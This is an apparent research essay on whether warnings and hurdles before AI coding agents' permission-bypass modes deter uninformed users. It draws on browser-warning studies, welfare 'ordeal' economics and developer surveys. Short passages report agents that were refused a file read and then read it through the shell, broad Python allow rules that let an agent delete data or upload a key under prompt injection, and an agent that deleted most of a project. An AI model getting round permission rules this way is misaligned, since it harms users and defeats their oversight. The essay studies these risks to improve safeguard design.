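Vendors have had good opportunities to measure how many users get past the hurdles. Microsoft, for example, could have counted how many people turned global auto-approve back on after the September 2025 reset. That count would have mixed the effect of the warning with that of the reset, because some people would not have noticed that the setting was off.

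Anthropic could also learn from its change of default, which reached individual and team plans before Enterprise plans and people who use Claude through cloud providers. It could compare how often each group started sessions in bypass mode before and after the first group's default changed, to see how use of a risky mode changes when a vendor removes the hurdle before a safer one. The effect of the new default would be hard to isolate, because Anthropic stopped charging individual and team users for the classifier's work in the same month, and large companies differ from individuals in many other ways.

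Even simple counts from the acknowledgement dialog would help: how many people saw it, how many declined, and how many of those later accepted. If a developer declines on Monday and accepts on Tuesday, the dialog has delayed them by a day. They may have read about the risk in between, or they may have had another afternoon of permission prompts. Anthropic's published figures don't distinguish that developer's later sessions from those of someone who accepted at once.

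## What experiments on warnings and extra steps show

No controlled experiments have compared hurdles in agent tools, but browser makers and university researchers have run such experiments on other software, many of them on browser warnings. Chrome and Firefox show a malware or phishing warning when a site is on a list of dangerous sites, which is rarely wrong. They show an SSL warning when they cannot set up a properly authenticated private connection to a site. Someone may be intercepting the traffic, but often the site's owner has misconfigured the server. With either kind of warning, the user can leave or click through.

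### Whether more clicks deter people

In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded how Chrome and Firefox users responded to 25.4 million of these warnings during normal browsing. The users had agreed to share usage data.

| Warning | Browser | Clicks needed to continue | Share of warnings users clicked through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | Firefox | 1 | 7.2% |
| Malware | Chrome | 2 | 23.2% |
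| Phishing | Firefox | 1 | 9.1% |
| Phishing | Chrome | 2 | 18.0% |
| SSL | Firefox | 3 | 33.0% |
| SSL | Chrome | 1 | 70.2% |

Chrome required more clicks than Firefox to get past a malware or phishing warning, yet its users got past more of them. For SSL warnings, the browser that required more clicks had fewer users get past. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once, when they see a warning, and that another click rarely changes their minds. Of the users who reached Firefox's third SSL step, a pop-up with technical details, 85% went ahead.

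The browsers differed in other ways, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of clicks. For example, Chrome showed a malware warning on a well-known site that had loaded a single bad advertisement, and users who trusted the site may not have believed the warning. Firefox also remembered by default a user's decision to accept a site's SSL error, while Chrome asked on every visit. If someone turned back from one site with an SSL error and continued to another nine times, Firefox would record one click-through in two warnings (50%), and Chrome would record nine in ten (90%).

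Claude Code's acknowledgement dialog works like Firefox's in this respect. A user who declines it once, accepts it once and then works in bypass mode for 200 sessions has accepted only half of the dialogs they saw. The acceptance rate for a one-time dialog can therefore be low even if a high share of sessions use the mode.

In *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning*, Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues randomly assigned Chrome installations to seven versions of the SSL warning and recorded 130,754 appearances over ten days in August 2013. Users clicked through 67.9% of Chrome's ordinary warnings but 56.1% of warnings copied from Firefox.

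The copy required two clicks instead of one, but 98% of those who made the first also made the second. This figure leaves out anyone who gave up before the first click, perhaps because they saw no button for continuing. Felt and colleagues suspected that the copy's text, layout or default button explained most of its effect. They also noted that 15% of users had turned back at Firefox's more complicated third step, compared with 2% at the copy's simple second click, so the effect of a step may depend on its complexity.

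Decoration made almost no difference to how often people clicked through the warnings. Removing the human figure from the copied warning, or restyling it in Google's colors, changed the click-through rate by less than half a percentage point. Adding a policeman, a criminal or a traffic light to Chrome's ordinary warning changed the rate by at most 1.4 points.

### Wording and visual emphasis

Google then redesigned the warning, as Felt, Ainslie and colleagues describe in *Improving SSL Warnings*. They wanted people to understand the danger, or at least to stay away from the site. The new text avoided technical terms and said that attackers might be trying to steal information such as passwords. The new layout made the safe choice a bright blue button and put the option to continue in plain gray text behind a link labeled "Advanced".

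An experiment in pre-release versions of Chrome compared the original SSL warning with one that had new text and one that had both new text and a new layout, using more than 4,000 warnings per version. Users turned back at 30.9% of the original warnings, 32.1% of those with only the new text, and 58.3% of those with both changes. In ordinary releases, the rate rose from 37% before the redesign to 62% after it, and was still 61% several months later. Novelty alone therefore can't explain the improvement, although most users saw at most one SSL warning a month and had little chance to get used to the design.

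The new layout changed both the visual emphasis and the number of clicks, so the experiment can't fully separate their effects. Emphasis probably accounted for most of the effect, since only 2% of the people who reached the simple extra click in the earlier trial turned back. But some users may not have realized that they could continue at all. Felt and colleagues worried about this because they wanted to persuade people without confusing or tricking them.

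The redesign improved understanding much less. In a separate survey, the researchers asked whether someone who ignored the warning while checking email might get malware or might have their email read by a hacker. With the new text, 49.2% correctly chose the hacker, up from 37.7% with the old text, but guessing would have produced about 50%. When the researchers asked which information was at risk on a bank's website, 18% correctly chose bank statements, whichever text they saw. Most people thought everything on the list was at risk, including documents on their own computer.

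A company that wanted fewer people to use bypass mode could copy this layout. If the browser results held here, many of the people who turned back would still not know what the mode removes. Deterring people without informing them might be acceptable for malware warnings, where turning back is almost always right. It is harder to justify for bypass mode, because the layout could also deter people who use the mode safely in a container.

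### Dialogs that make people look

*Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) tested ways to get people to notice the one piece of information that should decide their choice. The researchers recruited people online to review three games. They secretly ran the third game's site, which claimed to need new software and showed what looked like a Windows installation dialog. The dialog named the publisher as "Microsoft Corporation" for some participants and "Miicr0s0ft Corporation" for others. The 2,277 people who reached the dialog each saw one of 12 designs.

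Comparing the two publishers lets us tell whether a design makes people pay attention or merely annoys them. A design that only makes installation tiresome should reduce installations for both publishers, while one that makes people read the name should reduce them mainly for the fake publisher.

| Design | Installed with genuine publisher | Installed with fake publisher | Installed with fake publisher and couldn't identify its name afterwards |
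|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dialog | 63% | 61% | 51% |
| Publisher's name in yellow on black | 65% | 39% | 32% |
| Small pop-up asking the user to check the name | 68% | 55% | 46% |
| Name highlighted, with a five-second wait | 60% | 31% | 15% |
| User must type the name | 60% | 32% | 8% |

With the ordinary dialog, people installed the fake publisher's software almost as often as the real publisher's. The wait and the typing requirement roughly halved installations of the fake publisher's software and had little effect on installations of the real publisher's. The pop-up helped much less, probably because people could click OK without looking at the name.

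Shorter wording may also have helped. When Bravo-Lillo and colleagues shortened the text of the two choices and moved a warning about the publisher's control over the computer elsewhere in the dialog, 48% of participants installed the fake publisher's software and 77% installed the genuine publisher's. This complicates the Chrome result, in which new text changed almost nothing. Simpler wording might help people tell a safe case from a dangerous one without reducing how many continue overall. But they judged that this version performed relatively poorly and did not test it again.

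Paying attention did not always stop people from installing the software. In the typing group, 31 of 96 people installed the fake publisher's software, and 23 of those 31 could identify the misspelled name afterwards. In pilot tests, people who went ahead after noticing the errors often explained that their antivirus software would protect them.

In a second experiment, a dialog showed an online game asking for access to either a website cookie or every file on the computer. When the dialog highlighted the permission and imposed a five-second wait, 36% of people granted the harmless request and 27% granted the dangerous one. With a ten-second wait, the figures were 24% and 19%. The longer wait made people less likely to grant either request but didn't help them tell the two apart.

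Requiring people to type the permission cut dangerous grants from 51% with the ordinary dialog to 7%, but it also cut harmless grants from 57% to 23%. Typing deterred people here, unlike in the installation experiment. Most groups had fewer than 40 people, so these percentages are rough.

### What repetition does to attention

In a third experiment, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues made a dialog deliberately monotonous. They told participants to answer as many dialogs as they could in five minutes. At first only the "Yes" button worked, and a line of text showed how many dialogs they had answered. After about 150 seconds, that line changed to an instruction to press "No" and finish early.

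Only 14% of people with the ordinary dialog followed the instruction the first time it appeared. Yellow text on black, which had worked well on people new to it, did no better, at 15%. About 74% of people who had to type the line followed the instruction, as did 58% of those who had to move the mouse across it, a design called Swipe.

People also swiped faster over time, taking a median of 37 seconds per dialog at first and later under five. The researchers warned that the slower designs may have given people an extra reason to look for a way out of the task, which would exaggerate the benefit.

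Everyone in that experiment had seen many dialogs before the change, so it couldn't measure how much repetition had reduced attention. *Harder to Ignore?*, a follow-up by Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, varied the number of repetitions. With the ordinary dialog, the share of people who responded to the change fell to about a third as repetition increased. The share did not fall with Swipe and typing, the two designs that made people interact with the changing text.

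That second result is less certain than the first. In *Replication*, Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019) used the original software to repeat the test with the ordinary dialog and Swipe. The table gives the share of people who responded the first time the text changed.

| Dialogs seen before the change | Ordinary, original study | Ordinary, replication | Swipe, original study | Swipe, replication |
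|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 28% | 58% | 55% |
| 3 | 40% | 22% | 58% | 44% |
| 20 | 21% | 15% | 55% | 37% |

Swipe still worked better than the ordinary dialog in the replication, but the share of people who noticed the change fell from 55% to 37% as they got used to it. People can swipe across a line without reading it, so they may learn to do it automatically. Typing is harder to do without reading, but Busse and colleagues left it out, partly because participants in earlier work had found it annoying.

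They also ran a new experiment with 1,236 people, who were supposed to accept messages signed by the University of Bonn and refuse those from an unknown sender. Some participants earned 2.5 or 10 cents for each correct acceptance and lost all their earnings if they accepted one from the unknown sender. The two bonuses reduced the share of wrong choices by 12 and 14 percentage points compared with no money at stake. Seeing 20 dialogs beforehand raised that share by 16 points with the ordinary dialog, but by only about one point with Swipe. The evidence on Swipe is therefore mixed, since it resisted repetition in this experiment.

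Brain scans are consistent with the ordinary-dialog results. Busse and colleagues summarize studies by Anderson, Vance and others in which activity in the brain's visual processing center fell when people saw a familiar warning. Changing the warning's appearance reduced the effect, and a week-long experiment confirmed this. The drop in activity suggests that people take in less of a familiar warning, but it doesn't measure how many would make a dangerous choice.

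Chrome users showed a similar pattern. They clicked through 82% of warnings about an untrusted certificate issuer, the most common SSL error, and made about half of those decisions within 1.7 seconds. They clicked through only 57% of warnings about expired certificates, the least common of the three main errors, and took about a second longer. Akhawe and Felt interpret this as warning fatigue, but surprise could also explain the extra caution, because an expired certificate often appears on a site that used to work.

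### Which results carry over to auto-approve

Chrome's redesign had a large effect, but the same layout would likely have a smaller one on a bypass dialog, because users who enable auto-approve are probably harder to deter. They have usually looked for the option, and if they decline it, they have to answer permission prompts in this session and later ones. A browser warning interrupts someone who wanted to open a page, and they lose only that page if they leave.

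The redesign may work better on people who reach the dialog by mistake, such as the VS Code users who only wanted to approve terminal commands, because they have little reason to persist.

For everyone else, a closer comparison is with the browser users who had already clicked once to get past an SSL warning. People who launch Claude Code with `--dangerously-skip-permissions` have taken a similar first step. If they behaved like those browser users, a further dialog would stop between 2% and 15% of them, as a rough guide. The true share would still be a minority, but it could be lower because Claude Code users gain more from continuing, or higher because the dialog may be the first full explanation they have seen, whereas the browser users had already read a warning.

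The finding that one more click does little to deter people therefore probably holds for agent tools too. But these experiments didn't test large amounts of effort, such as half an hour spent setting up a container, and Akhawe and Felt thought that extra steps might start to deter people once they became difficult enough.

A short delay would also deter users of agent tools much less than it deterred participants in the permission experiment, who were testing a game for a small payment and could easily give up. A five-second wait at every launch would add up to less than 17 minutes over 200 sessions, while avoiding prompts saved more than eight hours in the earlier example. The wait might still help someone read the warning the first time.

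Forcing users to pay attention helps only if there is something useful to notice. Typing the publisher's name helped because a misspelled name revealed the danger. A bypass dialog that shows the same general warning everywhere offers no such clue. Typing "I accept responsibility" would make users notice those words, but wouldn't help them distinguish a throwaway project from their employer's billing system. A dialog could instead have them type the name of the project folder, next to a line stating that the agent is running outside a container. No experiment here tested such a design. Some participants recognized the fake publisher and installed its software anyway, which is a reason to expect only partial success.

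Project trust prompts are a better fit, because Claude Code and Gemini CLI show a list of settings in which one unusual line could reveal a problem. The experiments suggest that users who have to interact with that line are more likely to notice it than users who can just click "trust". The benefit would probably be smaller than in the installation experiment, because a rule that allows every Python command is harder to recognize as dangerous than a misspelled company name.

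The results on repetition apply most directly to permission prompts, which show a changing command inside a familiar frame, but they could overstate or understate how inattentive developers are. Participants had been told to work quickly and had nothing to lose, which probably made them less attentive than developers are with their own files. The effect of money in the replication supports this. But the participants' dialog changed within minutes, while a developer may approve hundreds of harmless commands over several weeks before a dangerous one appears, and by then may be paying even less attention.

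Even a dialog that appears only once can resemble others that people have learned to dismiss. In a field study by Böhme and Köpsell, which Busse and colleagues describe, users of an online anonymity tool were more likely to agree to a message that looked like a typical license agreement. An acknowledgement dialog that asks people to accept responsibility could prompt the same reflex.

Chrome's redesigned warning kept its effect for months, but most people saw it no more than once a month. This gives some support for repeating a bypass warning only in new projects, since a warning at every launch would appear far more often than Chrome's did.

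## Whether hurdles select informed users or persistent ones

Some people who turn on bypass mode understand what it removes, while others only want the prompts to stop.

### What it takes to be informed

Consent to an unsupervised mode is informed if the user knows what the mode permits and what could go wrong. Both kinds of knowledge can be tested. A user who knows what Claude Code's bypass mode permits can predict, for example, that the agent may change the shell's startup file without asking the user. Users who know the main risks can also explain how harm might come about, including through prompt injection, which is less obvious than a mistaken deletion.

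A third test is whether the user has acted on this knowledge, for example by making a recent backup, keeping production passwords out of the agent's reach, or setting the server to reject pushes to the main branch. The precautions needed depend on what is at stake, and an empty virtual machine needs very few. A person who understands the risks and still runs the agent among years of personal files has given informed consent, but a vendor that wants to prevent accidents would also want that person to take precautions.

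Asking people whether they understand agents is a poor substitute for these tests. *Let the Agent Do It?* combined 18 interviews with a survey of 115 practitioners. In the survey, 73.0% said they fully understood how agents behave and only 0.9% said they didn't understand at all. Almost half of the interviewees, who had to explain themselves at length, described partial understanding or none. The two groups aren't directly comparable, but the survey answers are also hard to reconcile with each other, since 62.6% of respondents doubted whether agents were doing what they claimed.

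### Ordeals as a way of sorting people

Economists have a theory of when a tiresome requirement lets the right people through. In welfare programs, a government often can't observe who needs help most. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, used the word "ordeal" for a pure burden that applicants must bear to qualify, such as a tedious administrative procedure. Suppose a payment is worth 100 units of well-being to one person and 10 to another. If applying takes 11 units from each, the first person still gains 89 and applies, while the second would lose 1 and doesn't, so the payment goes to the person who benefits more without the government having to observe who that is.

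An ordeal makes applicants worse off, so it is worthwhile only if better sorting makes up for that loss. It sorts best when it is less of a burden for the people it should admit. Nichols and Zeckhauser's example is paying for medical care only if the patient stays in a hospital. Most seriously ill people would want to be there anyway and lose nothing, while someone with a minor complaint would find the stay a burden.

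A hurdle before auto-approve is an ordeal in this sense, and it should favor informed users if they gain more from the mode or find the hurdle easier. They may gain more, because careful readers save the most time by turning permission prompts off. A hurdle at every launch could therefore admit them and deter people who click yes without reading. Experts also get more actions out of each instruction, which generally means more potential prompts. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) rated users' expertise from the transcripts of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. In typical novice sessions, each instruction set off about five actions by the agent, compared with 12 in expert sessions.

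But expertise in that study means knowledge of the task. An accountant who knows exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce counts as an expert, even if they have never heard of a shell startup file.

With bypass mode, hurdles can reverse this sorting and select less informed users. In the welfare example, each person knows what the payment is worth to them. But a developer who hasn't thought about accidents overestimates what bypass mode is worth, and so will put up with more to get it.

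A hurdle that takes effort can deter a developer who knows the risks of auto-approve but has done nothing about them, while letting through one who doesn't know the risks. Suppose auto-approve would save each of two developers 500 minutes over 200 sessions, and the hurdle would take each of them 400 minutes over the same period. The first expects to lose 200 minutes to accidents, leaving a net gain of 300, so the hurdle stops them. The second has never considered accidents and expects to gain all 500, so the hurdle doesn't stop them. If the first developer spends 30 minutes setting up a container that cuts the expected loss to 40, their expected gain rises to 430 and the hurdle no longer stops them.

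### When an application cost improved targeting, and when it made it worse

Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2013), in *Self-Targeting*, tested an ordeal in 400 Indonesian villages. The government was expanding a program that paid poor families about $130 a year for six years. Its eligibility test used roughly 30 easily observed facts about a household, such as its roofing material or whether it owned a motorbike. In some villages, officials visited potentially eligible households and enrolled those that passed. In the others, chosen at random, people had to travel a few kilometers to a registration site, wait in line and take the same test, losing about half a day's work.

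The application process selected much poorer people. Beneficiaries in villages where people had to apply consumed 21% less per person than those in villages with automatic enrollment, and the very poorest households were twice as likely to receive the money. Still, only about 60% of the very poorest applied.

It is surprising that half a day's work deterred better-off families from seeking six years of payments. Alatas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to the test that followed. Even the very poorest rarely had more than a 40% chance of passing, but a 40% chance of receiving around $780 in total was worth about $310 on average. A better-off family with a 5% chance could expect about $39, and many such families apparently decided not to apply. Making the journey longer turned away rich and poor in roughly equal proportions, so it did not improve the sorting.

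In the United States, an added hurdle had the opposite effect. In *Who Is Screened Out?*, Deshpande and Li (2019) studied the Social Security Administration's closing of local offices that helped people apply for disability benefits. The offices didn't make the medical decisions, so a closing made it harder to apply without changing who qualified. They compared areas that lost their nearest office with areas that lost theirs several years later.

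After offices closed, applications fell by 10% and the number of people who received benefits fell by 16%. If 100 people had applied before a closing and 50 had qualified, 90 would apply afterwards and 42 would qualify, so 8 of the 10 who dropped out would have been entitled to benefits. The closings most discouraged people with moderately severe conditions, little education and low earnings. Crowding at the remaining offices accounted for 54% of the fall in applications, and longer drives for only 4%.

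This contradicts the prediction that an ordeal deters people whose time is most valuable. Deshpande and Li show in an appendix that the same economic model gives the opposite result if the ordeal demands mental effort instead of time, because complicated forms are harder for the people the program is meant to reach. They measure targeting by the government's standard for who deserves benefits. Under the strictest standard they considered, the closings did more good than harm.

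Both programs tested applicants after they had gone through the effort of applying, but good sorting also depended on who found applying difficult. An acknowledgement dialog has no such test, so an unprepared user who clicks "accept" always gets bypass mode, whereas better-off Indonesian families expected to fail. Where a hurdle is technically demanding, as setting up a container can be, the American result suggests that it may sort people by skill, so that a cautious accountant could give up on a task that a reckless programmer finishes in ten minutes.

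### Pass rates and who gets through

How well a hurdle screens depends on the pass rates of informed and uninformed users and on how many of each wanted the mode in the first place. If *i* is the share of those users who are informed, *p* the share of informed users who pass and *q* the share of the others who pass, then:

informed share of those who pass = *ip* / (*ip* + (1 − *i*)*q*)

Suppose 100 people want bypass mode and 30 of them are informed. These numbers are invented, since no vendor appears to have measured the real ones.

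| Informed users who pass | Other users who pass | Total who pass | Informed share of those who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50 | 30% |
| 80% | 20% | 38 | 63% |
| 80% | 60% | 66 | 36% |
| 40% | 60% | 54 | 22% |

If informed users and others pass at the same rate, the informed share doesn't change. In the second row the hurdle works well, because 24 informed users pass and only 14 others do. In the third row, someone has published instructions that others can copy without understanding them. The same 24 informed users pass, but so do 42 others, and the informed share falls almost to where it started. The last row shows a warning that mostly deters the people who read it.

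The second row can turn into the third without any change by the vendor. A new hurdle may stop people who can't work out what to do, but once a blog post or a colleague supplies the right command, anyone who can find and paste it gets through. A vendor that measured how well the hurdle screened users in the first month could be badly wrong about it a year later.

If 30 of 100 users are informed, they must pass the hurdle at more than 2.3 times the rate of the others to make up a majority of those who get through. The required ratio is higher when fewer users are informed. If only 10 of 100 are informed, pass rates of 80% for them and 20% for the others would admit 8 informed users and 18 others, so the informed would make up 31% of those admitted.

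A second hurdle helps select informed users only if it tests something different from the first. Suppose informed users are twice as likely as others to pass each of two hurdles. If the results are independent, informed users are four times as likely to pass both. But if one copied set of instructions covers the launch option, the warning and the choice of account, everyone who follows it passes all three, and the later hurdles add nothing to the screening.

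### Knowing about risks and acting on them

Hurdles that selected informed users would reduce harm only to the extent that those users were more careful. The survey of 203 developers by Wu and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that they are. Of 201 respondents, 147 knew of at least one security or privacy incident, or a worrying practice, involving agents. Of those 147, 70% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review, compared with 43% of the 46 who reported no such knowledge.

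Developers who use agents heavily might both hear about more incidents and get more tired of prompts, so Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long respondents had used agents and how they had been recruited. The odds of approving without close review were still 2.8 times as high in the aware group (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 5.8). The interval is wide because few developers were unaware.

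Respondents who gave agents more autonomy didn't make up for it with more safeguards. The researchers compared autonomy in 11 kinds of work with the use of various safeguards and found no significant link in any of the 110 pairings. But greater autonomy went with more frequent approval without close review in 48 of 77 pairings. Developers who worried more about risks weren't more likely to use safeguards either, although they were somewhat more likely to take privacy measures such as removing sensitive details from their instructions. The 65 developers working on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving actions without close review more often than the others did, for six of the seven types of action.

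These findings concern how people answer permission prompts. They don't directly show who enabled an unsupervised mode or whether a hurdle selected them. They are also correlational, so awareness may not cause careless approval. Developers who approve carelessly may be the ones who run into incidents. The survey relied on people's own reports and did not cover allow rules. Approving without close review can also be sensible, for example when the command is familiar and the project is disposable. One practice covered by the awareness question was an agent putting a password into code, and people can hear of that without understanding what bypass mode permits.

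The survey also found that developers who inspected the agent's changes line by line were less likely to approve four types of action without close review, including destructive commands and requests to read secrets. A habit of checking may therefore be a better sign of caution than knowledge of past incidents. The same was not true of general care in reviewing code. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

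One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* had become more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents, while another had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. In the survey, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and the true share is probably higher, according to the study.

The same study shows that not everyone who skips prompts is careless. Three interviewees paid less attention when they worked in a controlled environment because they relied on the sandbox to contain mistakes, and 82.2% of survey respondents were more willing to grant permission in such an environment. Another interviewee sometimes went straight to bypassing permissions and hoped the agent would do the right thing. Counting sessions by mode could group this user with those who relied on a sandbox.

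Technical skill doesn't reliably make people heed warnings. In the browser study by Akhawe and Felt, people using Linux or pre-release versions of Chrome, who tend to be more technical, had some of the highest rates of clicking through warnings. Dark Reading's *Chrome Users More Likely To Ignore Security Warnings* reports the researchers' suggestions that such users may feel more confident in their computers' security, be more curious about blocked sites, or feel patronized. That confidence could be justified on a well-protected machine, but the figures don't show how often it was.

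Evidence about interruptions points the other way. Experienced Claude Code users approve more automatically but also interrupt more often, and Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* links these interruptions to moments when something seems unusual. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed. But only 34% gave a risky or destructive command as a reason for stepping in, while 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. So people who watch an agent closely may mostly be protecting the quality of the work.

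### What different gates select for

A hurdle can require effort, knowledge, preparation or someone else's authority, and each kind of gate makes its own mistakes.

| What the gate requires | Uninformed people it may admit | Informed people it may stop |
|---|---|---|
| Effort, such as restarting with a special option | Anyone who copies the command | Occasional users, who save little time |
| Knowledge, such as answers to questions about the mode | Anyone who copies the answers | People who misread a question |
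| Preparation, such as a container | Users of a ready-made container who don't know what it leaves exposed | People with a disposable machine that the tool doesn't recognize |
| Authority, such as an administrator's consent | Staff whose administrator approves everyone | Developers whose administrator doesn't understand their work |

A hurdle that takes effort selects for persistent users almost by definition. It may also favor people who are good at getting software to work. Anthropic found that when a session ran into trouble, users it rated as novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Getting past a hurdle is different from solving a coding problem, but if novices give up more readily on both, an awkward hurdle would keep more of them out. This could improve screening, since novices probably know less about the risks, but it wouldn't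 stop experts who know how to enable auto-approve and have never considered the consequences.

A preparation gate can protect uninformed users even when it fails to screen them out. In the earlier example, 42 uninformed people got through by following instructions. If the gate had required a well-configured container, the same instructions would have put all 42 inside one. They would have passed the test of precautions despite failing both tests of knowledge. But if the container they copied also holds their cloud password, passing the gate may make them more confident than they should be.

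An authority gate comes closest to the arrangement that worked in Indonesia, because a person has to ask and can be refused. A developer who can't explain why the task needs bypass mode may not bother to ask. This works only if the administrator questions each request. If everyone knows that requests always succeed, asking becomes a formality. The gate also changes whose understanding matters. When an organization accepts Claude Code's warning on its employees' behalf, the administrator may be fully informed while the people running the agent know nothing about the risks.

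### A comprehension check

The most direct way to admit informed users would be to test them. Before bypass mode started for the first time, the tool could describe a few situations and ask the user to predict what would happen, such as whether a prompt would appear before the agent uploaded a file to an unfamiliar server, or whether the agent could edit files outside the project. None of the vendors described here appears to use such a test.

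Guessing would be the first problem, because someone who knows nothing has a one-in-eight chance of getting three yes-or-no questions right. With five independent attempts, the chance rises to almost half. If the tool shows which answers were wrong, anyone can correct them and pass on the second attempt. Four possible answers per question would cut the chance of guessing right on the first attempt to one in 64, but with unlimited attempts, persistent people would still pass eventually.

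Copying answers would defeat the check faster. Answers to fixed questions would soon be published, and varying the questions would not help much, because the user's language model can answer them. Wu and colleagues faced this problem in their own survey. They note that AI agents can pass attention checks and produce human-looking answers, and they excluded five responses in which a bot or language model identified itself as such. A developer who wants to stop answering approval prompts has a stronger reason to use an agent than their respondents, who had only a few dollars to gain.

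The check could also turn away the wrong people. Questions about shells and network access might stop a careful user who isn't an engineer and whose machine holds nothing important, while letting through an engineer who has memorized the terminology. This would be the kind of mental burden that Deshpande and Li warn about. Translating the questions and avoiding jargon would reduce the problem, but simpler questions are also easier to answer by guessing.

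Even if a user passed a hurdle honestly, that pass would go out of date, as an accepted warning does. Thinking about risks in advance may also do little to improve later decisions. *Let the Agent Do It?* describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. The participants who could set policies in advance, based on an action's consequences, left most of those policies at "ask". The policies blocked less overreach than approving each action or having a model review actions, and people explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions when they came up.

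A comprehension check might be more useful for teaching users than for screening them. A user who gets a question wrong and reads the explanation could end up better informed, even if they only wanted to turn on auto-approve. How much users would learn is uncertain, since even with Google's clearer text for Chrome's warning, people's answers about the threat were no more accurate than guessing.

People would have much less reason to cheat if vendors asked the same questions about what bypass mode permits without making access depend on the answers. Vendors could invite a random sample of people who had accepted the warning and another of people who had declined it. Those who agreed to take part might be more careful than the rest, and some would still guess. But comparing the two groups would give a first estimate of whether the warning turns away people who don't understand the mode or people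 who do.

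## What deterred users do instead, and how well it protects them

A hurdle that keeps someone out of bypass mode reduces harm only if what they do instead is safer. Its benefit for each person it deters is the risk of bypass mode minus the risk of what they do instead.

A count of the users who turn back at a hurdle doesn't show how much it protects them, because that depends on what they do instead. Suppose a developer would lose an average of 10 hours of work a year to accidents in bypass mode. If the hurdle leads them to read every permission prompt carefully, and this cuts the loss to 2 hours, the hurdle saves 8 hours. If they stay in Manual mode but save allow rules that let nearly everything run, the loss might be 9 hours, and the hurdle saves only 1. The hurdle can also increase the loss. When Claude Code refuses to run in bypass mode because a developer's container runs as root, the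 developer may instead work directly on a laptop with broad allow rules, where an accident can do far more damage.

### Allow rules that grant almost as much as bypass mode

According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a shell allow rule by June 2026. Five percent allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters, programs such as Python that run whatever code they receive. Anthropic considers the interpreter rules essentially the same as allowing everything. The share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks.

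Anthropic's wording is unclear about whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are shares of all active users, 48% of users had a rule that allows practically anything, which is nearly everyone who had written a rule. If they are shares of those who had written a rule, about 24% of all active users had such a rule. UpGuard's finding that 14.5% of published settings files allowed any Python script fits the lower figure better, although its sample was unusual.

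Suppose a developer declines the bypass warning and works in Manual mode. The agent keeps asking to run small Python scripts that tidy a spreadsheet, so the developer adds a rule that allows every Python command. The status bar still shows Manual mode, and the developer has accepted no warning about what the rule permits. Later, the agent wrongly concludes that it should delete an old data folder. The shell's deletion command would trigger a prompt, but the rule lets the agent delete the folder with a line of Python without one. The same rule would let an agent under the influence of a prompt injection read the developer's server key and upload it.

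In 77 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues analyzed, shell commands could bypass the rules on an agent tool's built-in file functions. In some of these, the agent tried to read a file, was refused, and then read it through the shell.

An interpreter rule keeps some protection that bypass mode removes. Most other risky commands still prompt the user, as do edits made with the built-in file editor, so the user may catch an ordinary mistake. The rule protects much less against an attacker who can influence the wording of a command, because almost anything can be written in Python. The rule is also much easier to set up than bypass mode, which requires a special launch option and acceptance of a warning.

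Claude Code suspends these broad rules in auto mode but restores them when the user leaves it. A developer who switches from auto to Manual mode to supervise more closely could therefore end up with less review of Python commands, because the classifier no longer checks them and the restored rule lets them run without a prompt.

Wang and colleagues warn that options to always allow an action reduce fatigue but "silently widen the trusted surface". How much they widen it depends partly on which permissions the tool offers. For terminal commands in Copilot sessions, Microsoft makes a single approval the default, but users can choose to keep allowing the exact command or a prefix such as `npm run build`, and can limit that permission to one session. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, Codex asked to run a script that replaced one word in one file, and offered to stop asking about `sed -i`,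 which can change text in any file the user can edit.

A broad allow rule can be reasonable if something else limits the agent. An appendix to *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) provides a settings file that allows every shell command but turns on the sandbox and forbids several web tools, including the download program `curl`. A Python script could fetch a web page without `curl`, so the sandbox has to provide much of the protection. But the file doesn't turn off the option to retry a failed command outside the sandbox, and Anthropic warns that an allow rule can approve that retry without a prompt.

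Strict limits can also push people to remove a protection. Zhong and colleagues describe a Cursor user who disabled delete protection so the agent could clean up duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

### How often people stop a dangerous command

Users who save no rules have to judge each prompt themselves. To test how well people do this, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, so approving it did no harm.

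The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, from which the rest of this table follows:

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. As a second check after the classifier, they would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

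Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue explains only part of why they missed so many, since most testers approved the command even after few prompts.

There are good reasons not to apply these figures directly to developers. Anthropic commissioned the study and published it in its announcement of auto mode as the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also worked in a test environment, where they would have lost nothing if a folder had been deleted. In the dialog experiment by Busse and colleagues, putting a few cents at stake reduced wrong choices by 12 to 14 percentage points. An improvement of that size would have raised the testers' rate to about 27%, still far below auto mode's.

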